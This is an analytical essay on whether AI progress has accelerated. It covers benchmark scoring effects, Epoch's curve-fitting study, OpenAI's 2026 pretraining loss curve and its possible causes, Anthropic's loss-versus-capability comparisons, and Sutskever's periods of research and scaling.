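Patel and Han doubt that their ratio applies to the largest models. A small model can store little, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can still learn from the good parts of poorer text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a developer with a large budget would have to repeat many times. Much research on model design since 2019 also went into making larger training runs possible, for instance by stopping the numbers inside the network from growing out of control. Experiments with small models don't measure the benefit of this work, because small models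 rarely have the problem it solves.

Better data can set off a burst. AlexNet, for example, would not have been possible without ImageNet. But the improvements that Patel and Han describe came year by year, which fits gradual progress better than sudden jumps. These improvements could also run out, because developers can filter a fixed collection only so well. Patel and Han did not test whether text generated by models can extend the supply of data.

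### How a measure can create a burst

Strict scoring can make a smooth improvement look sudden, and so can the difficulty of a test. One standard formula for the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1, b is 0, and ability rises by two units every year:

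| Year | Ability θ | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% |

Ability grows at a constant rate, but the score rises by 10, 38, 38 and then 10 points. Anyone who looked only at this test would see a burst between the second and fourth years, followed by a slowdown.

Combining questions of widely varying difficulty removes most of this distortion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four broad measures to test whether progress had sped up. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and another was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch built the other two with the formula above, one from mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

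Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well the curves predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. Checking against later results matters because a curve that can bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, even if the bend is meaningless.

On three of the four measures, two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, predicted the results best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This is good evidence of a burst by the definition used here, and it weighs against the view that the choice of measure explains everything. The exact rate is less certain, because several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well.

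The three measures are not independent, though, because all of them concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. Developers also used more RL, models began to write out long reasoning, and each answer took more computation, all within a few months of each other, so the dates alone can't show which change mattered most.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and recent RL training has not focused on these conditions. If that is the reason, the burst was narrower than the other measures suggest. But the WeirdML record covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it may be too short to show an acceleration.

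### OpenAI's loss curve

All four of Epoch's measures test models that have finished every stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, covers pretraining alone. It gives the log-perplexity, or average cross-entropy per token, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own codebase that it held out of training. Pachocki regards log-perplexity as the best single guide to the pace of AI, because he thinks prompting, fine-tuning and RL mostly bring out abilities that pretraining has created.

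GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. A loss of 0.99 means roughly that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37%, compared with 40% at 0.91 and 45% at 0.8.

Researchers at METR fitted two connected straight lines to this record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

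Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than GPT-4's, though it came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the pretraining stage. However, loss doesn't measure cost, so OpenAI may also have improved its pretraining methods in those years and used the savings to make models smaller and cheaper.

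### Why the curve turned down in 2026

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a footnote in which OpenAI credits the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

Signs of such a delay had appeared a year earlier. In October 2025 Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP and at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs that OpenAI had at the start of 2025. The company also needed GPUs to serve its users and run experiments, and RL offered a cheaper way to improve models. Epoch's researchers expected pretraining to start growing again with GPT-6.

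GPT-4.5 also makes the turn look less abrupt. Mowshowitz notes that its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. OpenAI had therefore reached about that level in February 2025 with an unusually large model, before returning to smaller ones. Some of the fall in loss in early 2026 only brought it back to that level.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which could test the explanation. Extra compute would explain the fall if the newest models lay on the curve that fits the older ones. If they lay well below it, better methods or data would have to explain at least part of the fall.

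AI systems may also have begun to speed up the research that improves them. The main evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks examining confidential research and unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that date, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period already included the first reasoning models, so this acceleration is in addition to theirs.

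METR thought AI itself might have caused about 80% of this acceleration, but called the figure uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The assessment also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

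In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that researchers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI tools double useful labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its compute for experiments, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same share applied to the 80% that METR credited to AI, AI's own labour would account for 44%. Tadepalli's estimate is also less than half.

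How much of the rest to credit to AI depends partly on definition. Progress from extra compute could count as AI's contribution if a company bought the compute because AI tools had made its researchers more productive, but if it had already planned the purchase, that progress would have happened without the tools. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that part of the speed-up came from RL making progress easier, without any increase in research effort.

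The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of the first part of OpenAI's fall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. A model released around February must have been designed earlier, when agents were probably weaker still. By October the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. The Decoder reports that in the speedrun, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training only about 1% and 1.5% faster, starting from an already highly tuned version. AI's contribution could still have become important for models released later in the year.

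The third possibility is that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz relays this concern from Toby Ord but doubts it. He also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this.

Suppose the old tokenizer splits a passage into 100 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 90. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 90 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 90, but its average is now 1.00. An uncorrected tokenizer change in 2024 would have hidden some real progress and made the early part of the curve too flat, but it would not explain a fall that began in 2026.

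The test material could also exaggerate the recent fall if OpenAI began to include more code in its training data, because its models would then improve more at predicting code than at predicting other text. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general ability of early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The delayed arrival of research and compute remains the best-supported explanation for the start of the fall, partly because observers outside OpenAI had expected pretraining to grow again. It is much less clear how much AI contributed later.

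### Equal loss, unequal ability

Even an accurate measurement of loss covers only part of what a model can do. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but says it does not depend on the RL that follows pretraining.

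*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports the comparisons he made. They use Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, on which higher scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

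These figures are strong evidence that the burst of 2024 did not come from better pretraining. They also explain how OpenAI's loss curve could be nearly flat in the years when Epoch found faster progress. The size of the gaps is less certain. Benchmarks overrepresent the kinds of task on which developers use RL, so o3's lead over GPT-4o may be smaller in everyday work.

Pretraining may still have been important to the burst, despite Kaplan's comparisons. Pachocki thinks that GPT-4 was the first of OpenAI's models to use written reasoning productively, and that this led the company to train the skill directly. RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, so a slow improvement in loss could make a sudden improvement possible later, once somebody finds the right way to train the model further.

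A lower loss also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lower perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 55% every time, so it is always right, with a loss of 0.60. The second gives the right answer a probability of 95% on eight questions and 40% on the other two. It is right only 80% of the time, but its loss is 0.22 because it is so confident on the eight questions it gets right.

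It is also unclear how much a given fall in loss matters, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test. If the minimum were 0.3, a fall from 0.91 to 0.80 would remove 18% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.6, the same fall would remove 35%. Pachocki expects progress on the chart to appear to slow as models approach the minimum, even if each small fall in loss brings a larger gain in ability.

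### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, divided this history into periods in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many different ideas, and the years from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could rely on one recipe and improve their models by adding compute and data. He expected research to become decisive again, now with much larger computers, because data is finite and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models.

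The measurements fit these periods only loosely. The Transformer belongs to his age of research, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of its value appeared as budgets grew. In the second half of his age of scaling, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, and the largest gains came from a new use of RL. The loss fell fastest in 2026, after he had declared the age of scaling over. OpenAI credits both research and compute for that fall, so the fall doesn't clearly support or contradict him.

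Sutskever's main reason for wanting new ideas was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thought current models resemble the first student, with even more practice. He also argued that evolution can't fully explain the human advantage. It may have prepared people to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them quickly.

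Measurements of compute savings and pretraining loss don't test this claim, because a method can reach a given loss with a hundredth of the computation and still need just as many examples. The steady trend on WeirdML V2 is weak evidence for Sutskever's view, since those tasks are unlike the ones that developers train for. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against it, although practice on similar games may have contributed. A better test would measure how many examples each model in a series with falling loss needs to learn the same unfamiliar skill. Frank's study of word learning did something similar and found no sign that models learn faster as they gain experience, but his models were far smaller than those that companies now use.
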